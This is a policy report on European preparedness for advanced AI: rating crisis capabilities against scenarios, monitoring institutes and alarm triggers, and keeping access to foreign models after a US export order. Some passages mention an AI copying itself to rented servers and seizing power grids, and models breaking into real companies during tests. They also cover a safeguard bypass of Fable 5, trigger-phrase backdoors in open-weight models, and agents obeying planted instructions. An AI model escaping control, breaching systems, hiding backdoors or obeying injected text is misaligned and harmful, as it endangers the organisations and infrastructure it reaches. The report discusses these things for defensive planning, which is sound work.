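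The choice of scenarios can bias the result. The US government based its 2007 Target Capabilities List on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list tilted towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to keep this kind of bias visible by deciding in advance how their scenarios should differ. They start with four classes of threat and give each class three axes, each with two possible values.

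| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI capability in few hands or many | Harm tangible or intangible | AI has improved itself, or not |
| Concentration of power | Outcome intended or not | Actor authorised or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biological threats | Outcome intended or not | Actor authorised or not | AI capability in few hands or many |
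| AI and cyberattacks | Outcome intended or not | AI capability in few hands or many | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the planner looks for a scenario that fits each one. If several fit, the planner chooses the most severe. Doing this for each of four classes would give 32 scenarios, though the library currently has slightly fewer.

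The next step is to list what a government might need to do. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed AI systems". The full list has 65 of these pairs. Raters then take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer three yes-or-no questions, known as gates:

- **Applicable (A).** Does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the other fields blank.
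- **Deployable (D).** Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- **Necessary (N).** Would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically take its place?

Raters then give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) ranges from no noticeable difference to a change in the course of the crisis. Side effects, or externalities (X), range from expense and effort to severe harm, meaning damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk. Raters must write down their reasons before they give a score. They must also judge each capability at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know that it should act, so that they don't credit the state with hindsight.

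Finally, the planner applies a decision rule. Each scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human survival. Two of the rules are:

- No-regret score = share of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2
- Worst-case score = share of scenarios in which N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3

A capability gets a high no-regret score if it is useful in many crises and its drawbacks are tolerable, and a high worst-case score if it is indispensable in the gravest crises, whatever its side effects. Other rules count only decisive capabilities, only those with no drawbacks beyond the money and effort they require, or only those without a substitute. None of the rules uses probabilities, and a planner who prefers a different rule can apply it to the same ratings.

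### A worked example

The ratings below are invented. "N" marks a capability that is necessary in that scenario, and a dash means that it is not applicable.

| Capability | Ransomware wave (S = 1) | Engineered pathogen (S = 2) | AI copies itself to rented servers (S = 3) | AI takes over power grids (S = 3) | No-regret score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team with a named lead | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N | E2, X1 | E1, X1 | 3/4 | 0/4 |
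| Emergency software repairs | E3, X1, N | – | E2, X1 | E1, X1 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| Power to shut down data centres | E2, X3 | – | E3, X2, N | E3, X3, N | 1/4 | 2/4 |

Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team ranks first. It helps in three scenarios at little cost and is too weak to matter only in the power grid scenario. The shutdown power ranks last. It would slow a ransomware wave, but its side effects exceed the limit because hospitals and firms that had not been attacked would lose their computing. Its side effects also exceed the limit in the power grid scenario.

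The worst-case rule reverses the ranking. Only the two scenarios with S = 3 can count towards a capability's score, and the shutdown power is effective and irreplaceable in both. The other capabilities score zero. A planner who used only the no-regret rule would rank the shutdown power last and might never fund it.

The example also shows a weakness in the no-regret formula. Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but the score counts only the scenarios in which a capability passes. The shutdown power gets no credit in either the pathogen scenario, where it is irrelevant, or the ransomware scenario, where it does severe harm. A capability that worked well in three scenarios and caused a disaster in the fourth would tie with the crisis team. Planners therefore need to check separately for any X of 3.

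### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings each, and present the results as an illustration.

Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could begin with those capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. The paper suggests two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would work in an emergency.

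The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which coordination between institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems passed in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination is general enough to be useful in most crises, which may explain much of its success under the other rules.

Raters judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in a crisis and would have to prepare the rest in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what a state could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing agencies can do part of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once, so having ten of them might help a government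 little more than having none.

The paper also compares its scenarios with the five British futures. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, which the paper takes as a sign that the list is robust. That is a weak test, since a capability that matters in two futures may be wasted in the other three. Most of the scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, and the rule of choosing the most severe scenario pushes the library further in that direction. With no weights attached, the library's mix of scenarios acts as an unstated forecast of which futures are likely.

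In a full study of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, one rater would have to assess 1,820 combinations, making up to five judgements on each. The study would rank what states need in a crisis, but it would not measure what any particular government already has or indicate when to invest. It would also omit slower changes, such as the loss of jobs and tax revenue, which a national plan has to cover. A ministry could sensibly start with a smaller exercise that covers a dozen capabilities and uses its own outside experts.

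### Whether robust measures are strong enough

Measures that are acceptable in every future may be too weak for the one in which AI advances fastest. In the invented example, the no-regret rule ranked the power to shut down data centres last, although it was the only measure that would work in the two gravest scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations narrows its list further by preferring measures that are politically feasible and not tied to a single scenario. None of its twenty options is an emergency power to stop a dangerous AI system. The Centre also says that the EU's code of practice for AI models might need stricter additions in a Takeoff scenario.

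A plan can respond by adding a separate part for the rapid arrival of AGI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, calls for contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that the US government can act faster if one occurs. For instance, officials would work out in advance how to make safety testing and information-sharing compulsory in case voluntary arrangements with AI companies prove inadequate. The report also calls for regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. A European plan could contain draft emergency laws, a named authority for each and an agreed trigger for using them.

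Legal powers suit a contingency plan well because they cost little to prepare and most of their side effects arise only when someone uses them. A severe X rating is therefore a weaker reason to leave them out of such a plan than out of everyday policy. It is still a reason to strictly limit who can invoke them, because emergency powers over AI could help someone concentrate power.

Capacities that are slow to build are harder to keep in reserve. Secure data centres take years, and experienced staff are difficult to recruit during a crisis. The Centre for Future Generations itself argues that these capacities would have to be in place before a Takeoff. Governments would therefore have to pay for some of the contingency part now, while many of them still doubt that AGI will arrive quickly, and they would run into Hammond's problem of limited capacity. The worst-case rule can at least limit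 the cost. In the pilot, only four capabilities were needed in scenarios that threatened human survival but in none of the lesser global catastrophes. All four were ways of containing AI, and they covered its computing power, the models, their deployment and the infrastructure around them.

Someone also has to check that the contingency plan exists. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

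## Monitoring AI progress and setting triggers for action

A contingency plan for the rapid arrival of AGI is of little use unless someone notices in time that AI is advancing that fast. Governments need experts who can find out what the newest models can do, and triggers that connect their findings to planned measures. Europe has started to build institutions for this monitoring, but triggers have received much less attention.

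### From a new model to a minister's desk

Knowledge about a new AI model has to pass through four stages before a government can act on it.

1. **Access.** Government experts get to use the model, ideally before its release.
2. **Testing.** They measure what it can do under controlled conditions, for instance whether it can break into a simulated company network, and they try to get round its safeguards.
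3. **Interpretation.** Analysts work out what the results mean for the country. If a model can exploit a newly discovered software flaw within hours, hospitals have less time to repair their systems.
4. **Advice.** Someone presents the conclusion to a minister who can act on it, early enough to make a difference.

Germany's monitoring failed at an early step in the case of Mythos, the Anthropic model that in April 2026 found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the Mythos series before release, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. In June the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised a German institute whose experts would quickly test models such as Mythos and advise the government, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*.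 But in late October the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos and had still not run its own tests, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. The German government had to rely on other people's findings, whether because Anthropic withheld the model or because the BSI was not ready to test it.

EU bodies had similar trouble. In June, The Decoder found no official confirmation of any successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI on testing. Bloomberg had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access to Mythos, but the agency declined to comment.

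The EU also relies on outside testers. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) concedes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It relies on research by the British institute to describe how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks.

The British institute has a "strategic awareness team" for interpretation. The team tracks warning signs and writes briefings for decision-makers. Negele and colleagues judge the EU AI Office too small to do this for the EU institutions, let alone for 27 governments.

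Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes regular situation reports to the chancellery, the main ministries and the National Security Council. But according to mobiFlip, the German government told parliament that it does not currently plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, and pointed to its continuous monitoring instead. Continuous monitoring may well detect a problem, but if regular reports were required, someone would have to explain the problem to ministers.

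### Budgets, staff and mandates

In their study, Negele and colleagues compare the initial funding of the EU AI Office (€46 million) with that of the UK AI Security Institute (£100 million, or about €113 million). Their announcement of a webinar on the study doesn't mention that these are starting sums, which makes them look like current budgets.

The British institute now receives £66 million a year, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The figure for the AI Office dates from its launch and may be out of date. The office also has to pay for enforcing the AI Act, whereas the British institute only does research and gives advice, so the gap in spending on monitoring alone was probably wider than the comparison suggests.

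| Institution | Money | Staff | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46 million at the start | Too few to brief EU institutions and governments | Supervises general-purpose AI, no role in defence or national security |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at the start, now £66 million a year | More than 250 | Research and advice, including on national security |
| INESIA (France) | Less stable than the UK institute's, according to critics | From existing institutes | Evaluation and security, including national security |
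| AISI Deutschland | Proposals from €60 million a year upwards | So far from two federal agencies | Research and advice, final scope undecided |

The staff figure for the British institute comes from Bitkom. It excludes civil servants who work on AI policy elsewhere in the British government. Bitkom, citing British officials, puts their number at 150 or more.

Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the German institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The annual sum is close to the British institute's budget of about €76 million at Bitkom's exchange rate, and the start-up sum is slightly below the British one. But the British institute also has priority access to government computing, so a German institute that had to rent its own could do less testing for the same money. The "€250 million for safe AI" in German headlines is the ceiling of a framework contract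 for AI platform services, not funding for the institute.

France combined existing institutes rather than creating a new organisation. The group is called INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, and the national security secretariat and the economics ministry are jointly in charge of it. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues fear rivalry between the member institutes and think INESIA lacks the flexibility of the British model.

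Germany has started in a similar way. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, and AISI Deutschland began work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a virtual body with staff from two agencies. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the BSI handles "security", meaning protection against attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency handles "safety", meaning unintended failures. This division may be hard to maintain in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that their models broke into the systems of real companies during tests, which is both a malfunction and a cyberattack.

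The institute's scope is also still undecided. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced a broader second phase. Pralle and colleagues want the institute to cover specialised models as well, such as those trained on genomes, which could help someone design a pathogen.

### What the Commission can test, and when

The British institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. According to Bitkom, companies grant this access voluntarily because they benefit from the institute's expertise. Pralle and colleagues point to recent reports that even the British institute does not always get access easily.

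Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information about a general-purpose model, request access to evaluate it and require the provider to reduce risks. It can also fine providers of the most powerful models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the market. These powers are less useful for a model that a company is still developing or keeps for internal use, because the AI Act mainly concerns models on the EU market. To use them, the Commission also needs staff who know what to look for once they have access.

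A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office in this work. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that the Commission presented the newly appointed panel to national representatives. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission may then investigate. This comes close to a trigger, but the Act sets no measurable threshold for an alert and does not oblige the Commission to act on one.

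In its July plan, the European Commission promised to support a new European capacity for evaluating models before release. It will issue a call for this, with a target date of 2027. The evaluators must cover cybersecurity, may cover other fields such as biotechnology, and are supposed to give early warning of risks. The Commission will also propose criteria that outside evaluators should meet under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

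Providers will not need the new testing centre's consent to release a model. The Commission describes the centre as "a European choice" for outside evaluations, which implies that providers can choose another evaluator. The AI Office would still receive any available reports from that evaluator if the provider follows the code, but it would not have designed the tests. If AI capabilities keep growing at the pace of recent years, a centre that opens in late 2027 will also miss several generations of models.

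### Why it is hard to hire the right people

A body of this kind must compete with AI companies for researchers. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. Public employers usually have fixed salary scales and slow hiring procedures. The AI Office has less freedom than the British institute over both pay and hiring, which makes it harder to recruit technical staff quickly.

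German law contains an additional obstacle, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, which forbids organisations that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom and Pralle and colleagues both favour a solution in which the government would set up the institute as a wholly owned limited company (GmbH) and parliament would pass a law exempting it from the pay rule.

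Germany already has such a company in SPRIND, its agency for high-risk innovation. Under a law passed in 2023, SPRIND can decide for itself to pay above the federal level where there are compelling reasons. It can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years, which would suit an institute whose research priorities change within months. Without these exemptions, a GmbH would face much the same limits as an agency. In July 2026 the government could not yet say which legal form it would choose.

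Bitkom expects the mission, the quality of the work and freedom from bureaucracy to matter more than salaries in attracting staff. The British institute, exempt from many civil service rules, recruited a team of leading researchers within eleven weeks, and the then prime minister helped persuade the first of them to join. Bitkom therefore wants Germany to start by finding a technical director with an international reputation. It proposes releasing the institute's budget in stages as top staff arrive. This would protect taxpayers from paying for an empty institute, but researchers with secure jobs may hesitate to join one whose funding depends on the next few hires.

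Developers may also refuse to share secrets with a body that is too close to a regulator. The Federal Network Agency, one of the two agencies that now form the core of the German institute, helps to enforce the AI Act. A company could fear that the agency would use findings from a voluntary test to ask the Commission for enforcement action. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

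That would make access easier to get, but an institute that found a dangerous flaw in a particular model could not tell the authorities that could act on it. An agreement with the developer, signed before testing, could solve this by listing the few kinds of finding that the institute must pass on, such as that a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon.

### What a trigger consists of

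Even a well-staffed institute can issue a warning that nobody acts on. A trigger reduces that risk by setting out in advance what will be measured, what threshold calls for action, who is responsible and what the response will be.

In a hypothetical example, two institutes test every new frontier model on the same simulated hospital network (the measurement). If a model takes over the network without human help in at least half of its attempts (the threshold), a named official at the national cybersecurity agency must confirm the result within three days (the owner). Once she confirms it, hospitals receive a warning, and repair teams that the state has already paid for start work (the response). The trigger fails if any of these four parts is missing. Without an owner, for example, each agency can assume that another is checking the result.

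The person responsible for a trigger should not be someone who would look bad if it were met. For drastic measures, meeting the trigger can require the government to act within a set period or explain publicly why it has not. Who makes that decision depends on how the EU and its member states divide their powers.

### The problem with month-long tasks

Negele and colleagues give AI that can work on its own for a month, or about 160 working hours, as a possible trigger for faster decision-making, but this is hard to measure. The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long the tasks take human professionals. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. The model itself may need far less time.

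METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find a model's horizon, testers need both tasks it can complete and tasks that are too long for it. If it completes most of the longest tasks, they can say only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. METR's spring 2026 estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". A threshold of 160 hours is ten times the longest horizon METR can reliably measure with these tasks.

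AI could go from 16 to 160 hours quickly, as this takes about 3.3 doublings. Bitkom, citing METR, gives a doubling time of roughly three months since 2024 and seven months since 2019. Counting from spring 2026, models would reach 160 hours in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The trend could break, but if it holds, models may cross the threshold before anyone can measure it.

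The required reliability and the choice of field also matter. At the 80 per cent reliability in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, AI could handle tasks of only about three hours by spring 2026, less than a fifth of the length it could handle at 50 per cent. METR has found similar growth in mathematics, autonomous driving and scientific questions, but at different absolute levels. A trigger defined only as "month-long tasks" could therefore go off years apart depending on who interprets it.

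One remedy is to pay for longer tests. If European institutes commissioned 20 tasks of 160 hours each and had three professionals complete every task for comparison, the work would take 9,600 hours. At €100 an hour, that would cost just under €1 million, a little over 1 per cent of the annual budget that Bitkom proposes for the German institute. Writing the tasks and running the models would cost extra. The institutes would also have to keep the tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or not.

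Another remedy is to set the threshold lower. Governments should do this anyway, because most measures take time to prepare:

- Alarm threshold = critical level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If a ministry needs twelve months to prepare for models that can handle 160-hour tasks, and time horizons double every three months, it has to start four doublings earlier, when models can handle 10-hour tasks. Models have already passed that point. If horizons double every seven months, the trigger should be set at about 49 hours, which METR cannot yet measure reliably. On the faster trend, a government should therefore start its year-long preparations now, without waiting for a trigger. Triggers are more useful for measures that it can put into effect within weeks.

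### Other signals and how they fail

Governments could also base triggers on AI's effects instead of its capabilities. Negele and colleagues mention widespread disruption of the labour market as a possible trigger. Unemployment figures are public, regular and independent of AI companies, but they rise in every recession, so a simple threshold would often cause false alarms. Comparing occupations that AI can largely perform with those it cannot would help to filter out the business cycle. Missed alarms are a greater worry, because firms may stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. By the time the change is clear in the statistics, it is too late for measures that take a year to prepare. Labour-market data are therefore better suited to triggering support for workers than to warning of AGI. The German institute would probably not monitor them anyway if it kept to the national security focus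 that Bitkom recommends.

Incident reports show what AI systems do outside the laboratory. The number of reports can rise because companies report more, and some incidents reflect a badly configured test more than a model's abilities. A trigger should therefore depend on how serious an incident is, not on how many there are. Reports can also come late. Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models dated back to April 2026, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A European trigger that depended on those reports would have gone off about three months late.

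Several AI companies publish capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds could give the earliest warning, because the companies know their models months before anyone else. But the companies also write the definitions, do the measuring and can revise both. A company that would have to delay a product has a reason to find that its model falls just short. A company may also declare a level reached too early, as a precaution or because it makes the product sound impressive. Governments could respond to such a declaration with an immediate independent test, which would be cheap even if the alarm proved false.

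The remaining option that Negele and colleagues mention is demonstrations of misuse, which are more direct evidence of danger. If testers show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, ministers do not need to interpret a trend line. But what works in a test may fail in a real laboratory, and testers may miss a dangerous capability because they did not try hard enough to find it.

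Since every signal can fail, a plan should combine several. The figures below are invented. They are for three signals, each of which gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years and misses 30 per cent of real events, independently of the others.

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, used alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three signals | 27% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 22% |
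| All three | 0.1% | 66% |

A single signal is enough to trigger inexpensive measures, such as extra tests or a meeting of the crisis team, because a false alarm would do little harm. For expensive or intrusive measures, requiring two of the three signals is a better rule. Waiting for all three would mean missing most real events.

Real signals are not fully independent. Incident reports and declared thresholds both come from the AI companies, so a company that conceals one problem could suppress both signals. At least one signal should therefore come from tests that a public institute designs and runs itself.

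## Keeping access to AI systems that other countries control

Public institutes can test a foreign AI model only while its developer and the developer's government let them use it. Hospitals, banks and power companies that build their work around such a model need the same permission. A preparedness plan therefore has to provide assured access, which Europe did not have in June 2026. Assured access means use of an AI system or chip supply that a foreign government or company cannot easily cut off.

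### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

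The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

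Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. By Anthropic's account, officials had seen a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it gave the same tasks to weaker models and that they could also do them. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check it.

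The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a rule against diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to all foreigners. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that remote use of cloud software was not one. One American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

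Allies got no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), which also lists NATO among the organisations that lost access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an offer to use Mythos but had not yet settled the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The cutoff therefore probably interrupted ENISA's negotiations rather than taking away a tool it was already using. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported.

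Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, all of them American according to Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research. ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. It had gained access by 10 September, more than ten weeks later, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

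The interruption probably did little lasting damage, because the models were three days old and a firm that had adopted Fable 5 could go back to its previous model. The same order would do far more harm to an economy that had relied on one generation of AI for two years and had laid off the people who used to do the work. Another order would also be easy to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other department had reviewed this one and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

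### Which uses need European control

Europe cannot protect every use of AI against a cut-off, and for most uses trying would waste money. Negele and colleagues suggest three tiers. Military, intelligence and critical infrastructure uses would be under full European control, a middle tier would depend on foreign systems with guarantees, and the rest would rely on ordinary purchases.

The European Commission already has a scale for part of this. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, written for the Commission's own cloud purchases, has five levels:

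- **Level 0.** Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- **Level 1.** EU law applies formally, but the EU can hardly enforce it.
- **Level 2.** The EU can enforce its law, but important foreign dependencies remain.
- **Level 3.** Foreign companies have only marginal control.
- **Level 4.** Technology and operations are fully European, with no critical dependency on anyone else.

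The table applies both schemes to a hospital, a power-grid operator and an intelligence service. The assignments are one plausible reading and do not come from the Commission.

| Use | Tier | Suitable cloud level | What a cut-off should mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: drafting discharge letters | Ordinary purchase | 2, because of patient data | Doctors write the letters or change supplier within days |
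| Hospital: flagging urgent scans | Dependence with guarantees | 3 | A model on a server in the region takes over within minutes |
| Grid operator: searching its software for flaws | Dependence with guarantees | 1 or 2, because the best models are American | A weaker model continues the search |
| Grid operator: balancing supply and demand | Full control | 4 | No interruption |
| Intelligence service: analysing intercepted messages | Full control | 4 | No interruption |

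It makes more sense to assign tiers to individual tasks than to whole organisations, based on how long the organisation could manage each task without the AI system. EU law treats many hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a strict reading of tiers for whole organisations would require a fully European AI system even for discharge letters.

The grid operator has a harder problem because full European control would deny it the strongest tools for finding software flaws, while attackers might have them. Its security team should probably use the best foreign model it can get, on copies of the software and well away from the control room, and accept that it may lose access. The operator could not have relied on the June exemption because the approved defenders of critical infrastructure were American.

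The intelligence service cannot currently reach level 4, because an AI system that runs on American chips has a critical foreign dependency even if its model and staff are European. According to UA.News' *Virkkunen urges cooperation on AI chips only with highly trusted partners*, Virkkunen acknowledged in November 2026 that Europe depends heavily on a few American companies for AI chips. The service can instead aim for level 3 and keep spare chips in storage.

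The levels on the Commission's scale describe who controls a service and under which law. A plan also needs to check that a service is capable enough for the job and set a time limit for replacing it if it stops, but the scale does neither. A hospital that buys a level 3 service learns more from the rating about who owns the supplier than about how its scans would be handled if the service stopped.

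### Agreements that guarantee access

A contract with an AI company would not have helped in June, because the company could not lawfully have kept its promise. A useful guarantee has to come from the US government. It might resemble Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which lifted the requirement for "entities identified in Annex A", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). European governments could negotiate a similar list in advance that includes ENISA, the national cybersecurity agencies, grid operators and the larger hospital groups. They could also ask for ninety days' notice instead of ninety minutes, which would give most organisations time to switch.

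In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can develop models to rival Mythos. He wants contracts for access that are tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, venture capital investor Judith Dada supports a similar exchange, in which Europe would provide sites for American data centres in return for access. *Europe 2031* also recommends this exchange.

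The companies' expensive buildings in Europe give them a reason to lobby Washington on Europe's behalf, since an order that cut Europe off would leave those buildings underused. But a government that believes its security is at stake can overrule its companies, as Washington did in June, and it can break its promises. An access agreement can therefore only make cut-offs rarer and slower. That is enough for the middle tier, but an intelligence service should not depend on such an agreement.

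### Foreign models on European soil

Hosting the models in European data centres, which American cloud companies advertise as a form of sovereignty, would not alone have made a difference in June. The order concerned who used the models and applied wherever those people were. A company in Seattle that controls a data centre in Frankfurt can cut off its German users at once.

Hosting helps much more if a European operator holds its own copy of the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) and has the right to keep running them if the supplier withdraws. The model would receive no further updates and slowly fall behind, but hospitals could still use it to read scans. Developers have good reasons to refuse, because the weights are their most valuable secret and every additional copy is another target for thieves. They might agree to provide an older model, which would be good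 enough for a hospital, if it were kept in a data centre with very strict security.

The US government could also forbid the transfer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put export controls on model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it and has now formally repealed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The repeal removes a general obstacle, but another letter like the one in June could block a particular delivery.

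The rule that replaced it, in force since 19 November 2026, extends American control to foreign data centres. Advanced US chips now need a licence in any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This applies even to chips already installed, if the operator later takes on such a customer. The rule as written poses no threat to European hospitals. But the US government now claims authority over how owners use American chips years after the sale, and it could extend that claim to other customers.

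### Several suppliers

The cheapest protection is a second supplier. When the models were blocked in June, anyone who had prepared could switch to another model from Anthropic or a competitor within minutes. Many organisations first had to find out where they were using the blocked models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, National Law Review advised companies to check internal tools, customer systems and automated agents for connections to them, including any that adopt the newest model automatically. A plan could require operators of essential services to keep an inventory of these connections and practise switching models once a year, because a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another.

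Having a second American supplier protects against an order aimed at one company, but much less against a change in American policy. Mayer Brown notes that on the day of the partial exemption, another US developer announced that it would give its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this but had not ordered it. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the French government's advisory body on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes the American approach as close to the Chinese one, with the state asserting control over the technology.

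At least one supplier for the middle tier should therefore be outside US jurisdiction, but Europe has few candidates. The Next Web reported that BNP Paribas, a large French bank, and the AI company Mistral had begun work on an alternative to Mythos before the order. But Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told journalists that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. A weaker model may be enough as a reserve, and whether Europe should pay to close the gap is a separate question about domestic models and data centres.

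### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models are the only ones that no government can take back after they have been downloaded. A hospital group that has the weights can run the model for as long as it has enough compute. It has to secure that compute before foreign AI services are cut off, because everyone else will be looking for compute that day.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, measured by a combined index of benchmark results. The lag in everyday work may be longer, because the estimate predates the Mythos models and some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. In more recent tests by Anthropic, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. This is limited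 evidence and does not show that Kimi K2.7 equals Fable 5, since by Anthropic's account the report involved only routine security work.

Being a few months behind the newest AI models hardly matters for writing hospital discharge letters, but it could be decisive in cyber defence, because attackers may be using those models.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A hospital that runs one on its own servers does not send patient data to China, which removes the most common worry, but other risks remain. Developers can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then, for example, to write code with a hidden flaw. Testers have no dependable way to rule this out. Carelessness may be a more likely problem than sabotage. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were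 on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The centre is part of a government that wants the world to buy American AI, and the model is now old, but a European institute could repeat the test on current models in a few weeks.

The risk depends on the task. A Chinese model that drafts letters for a doctor to read can do limited harm, but one that writes control software for the power grid could do a great deal. An intelligence service should keep Chinese models away from secret material unless the computers running them have no outside connection.

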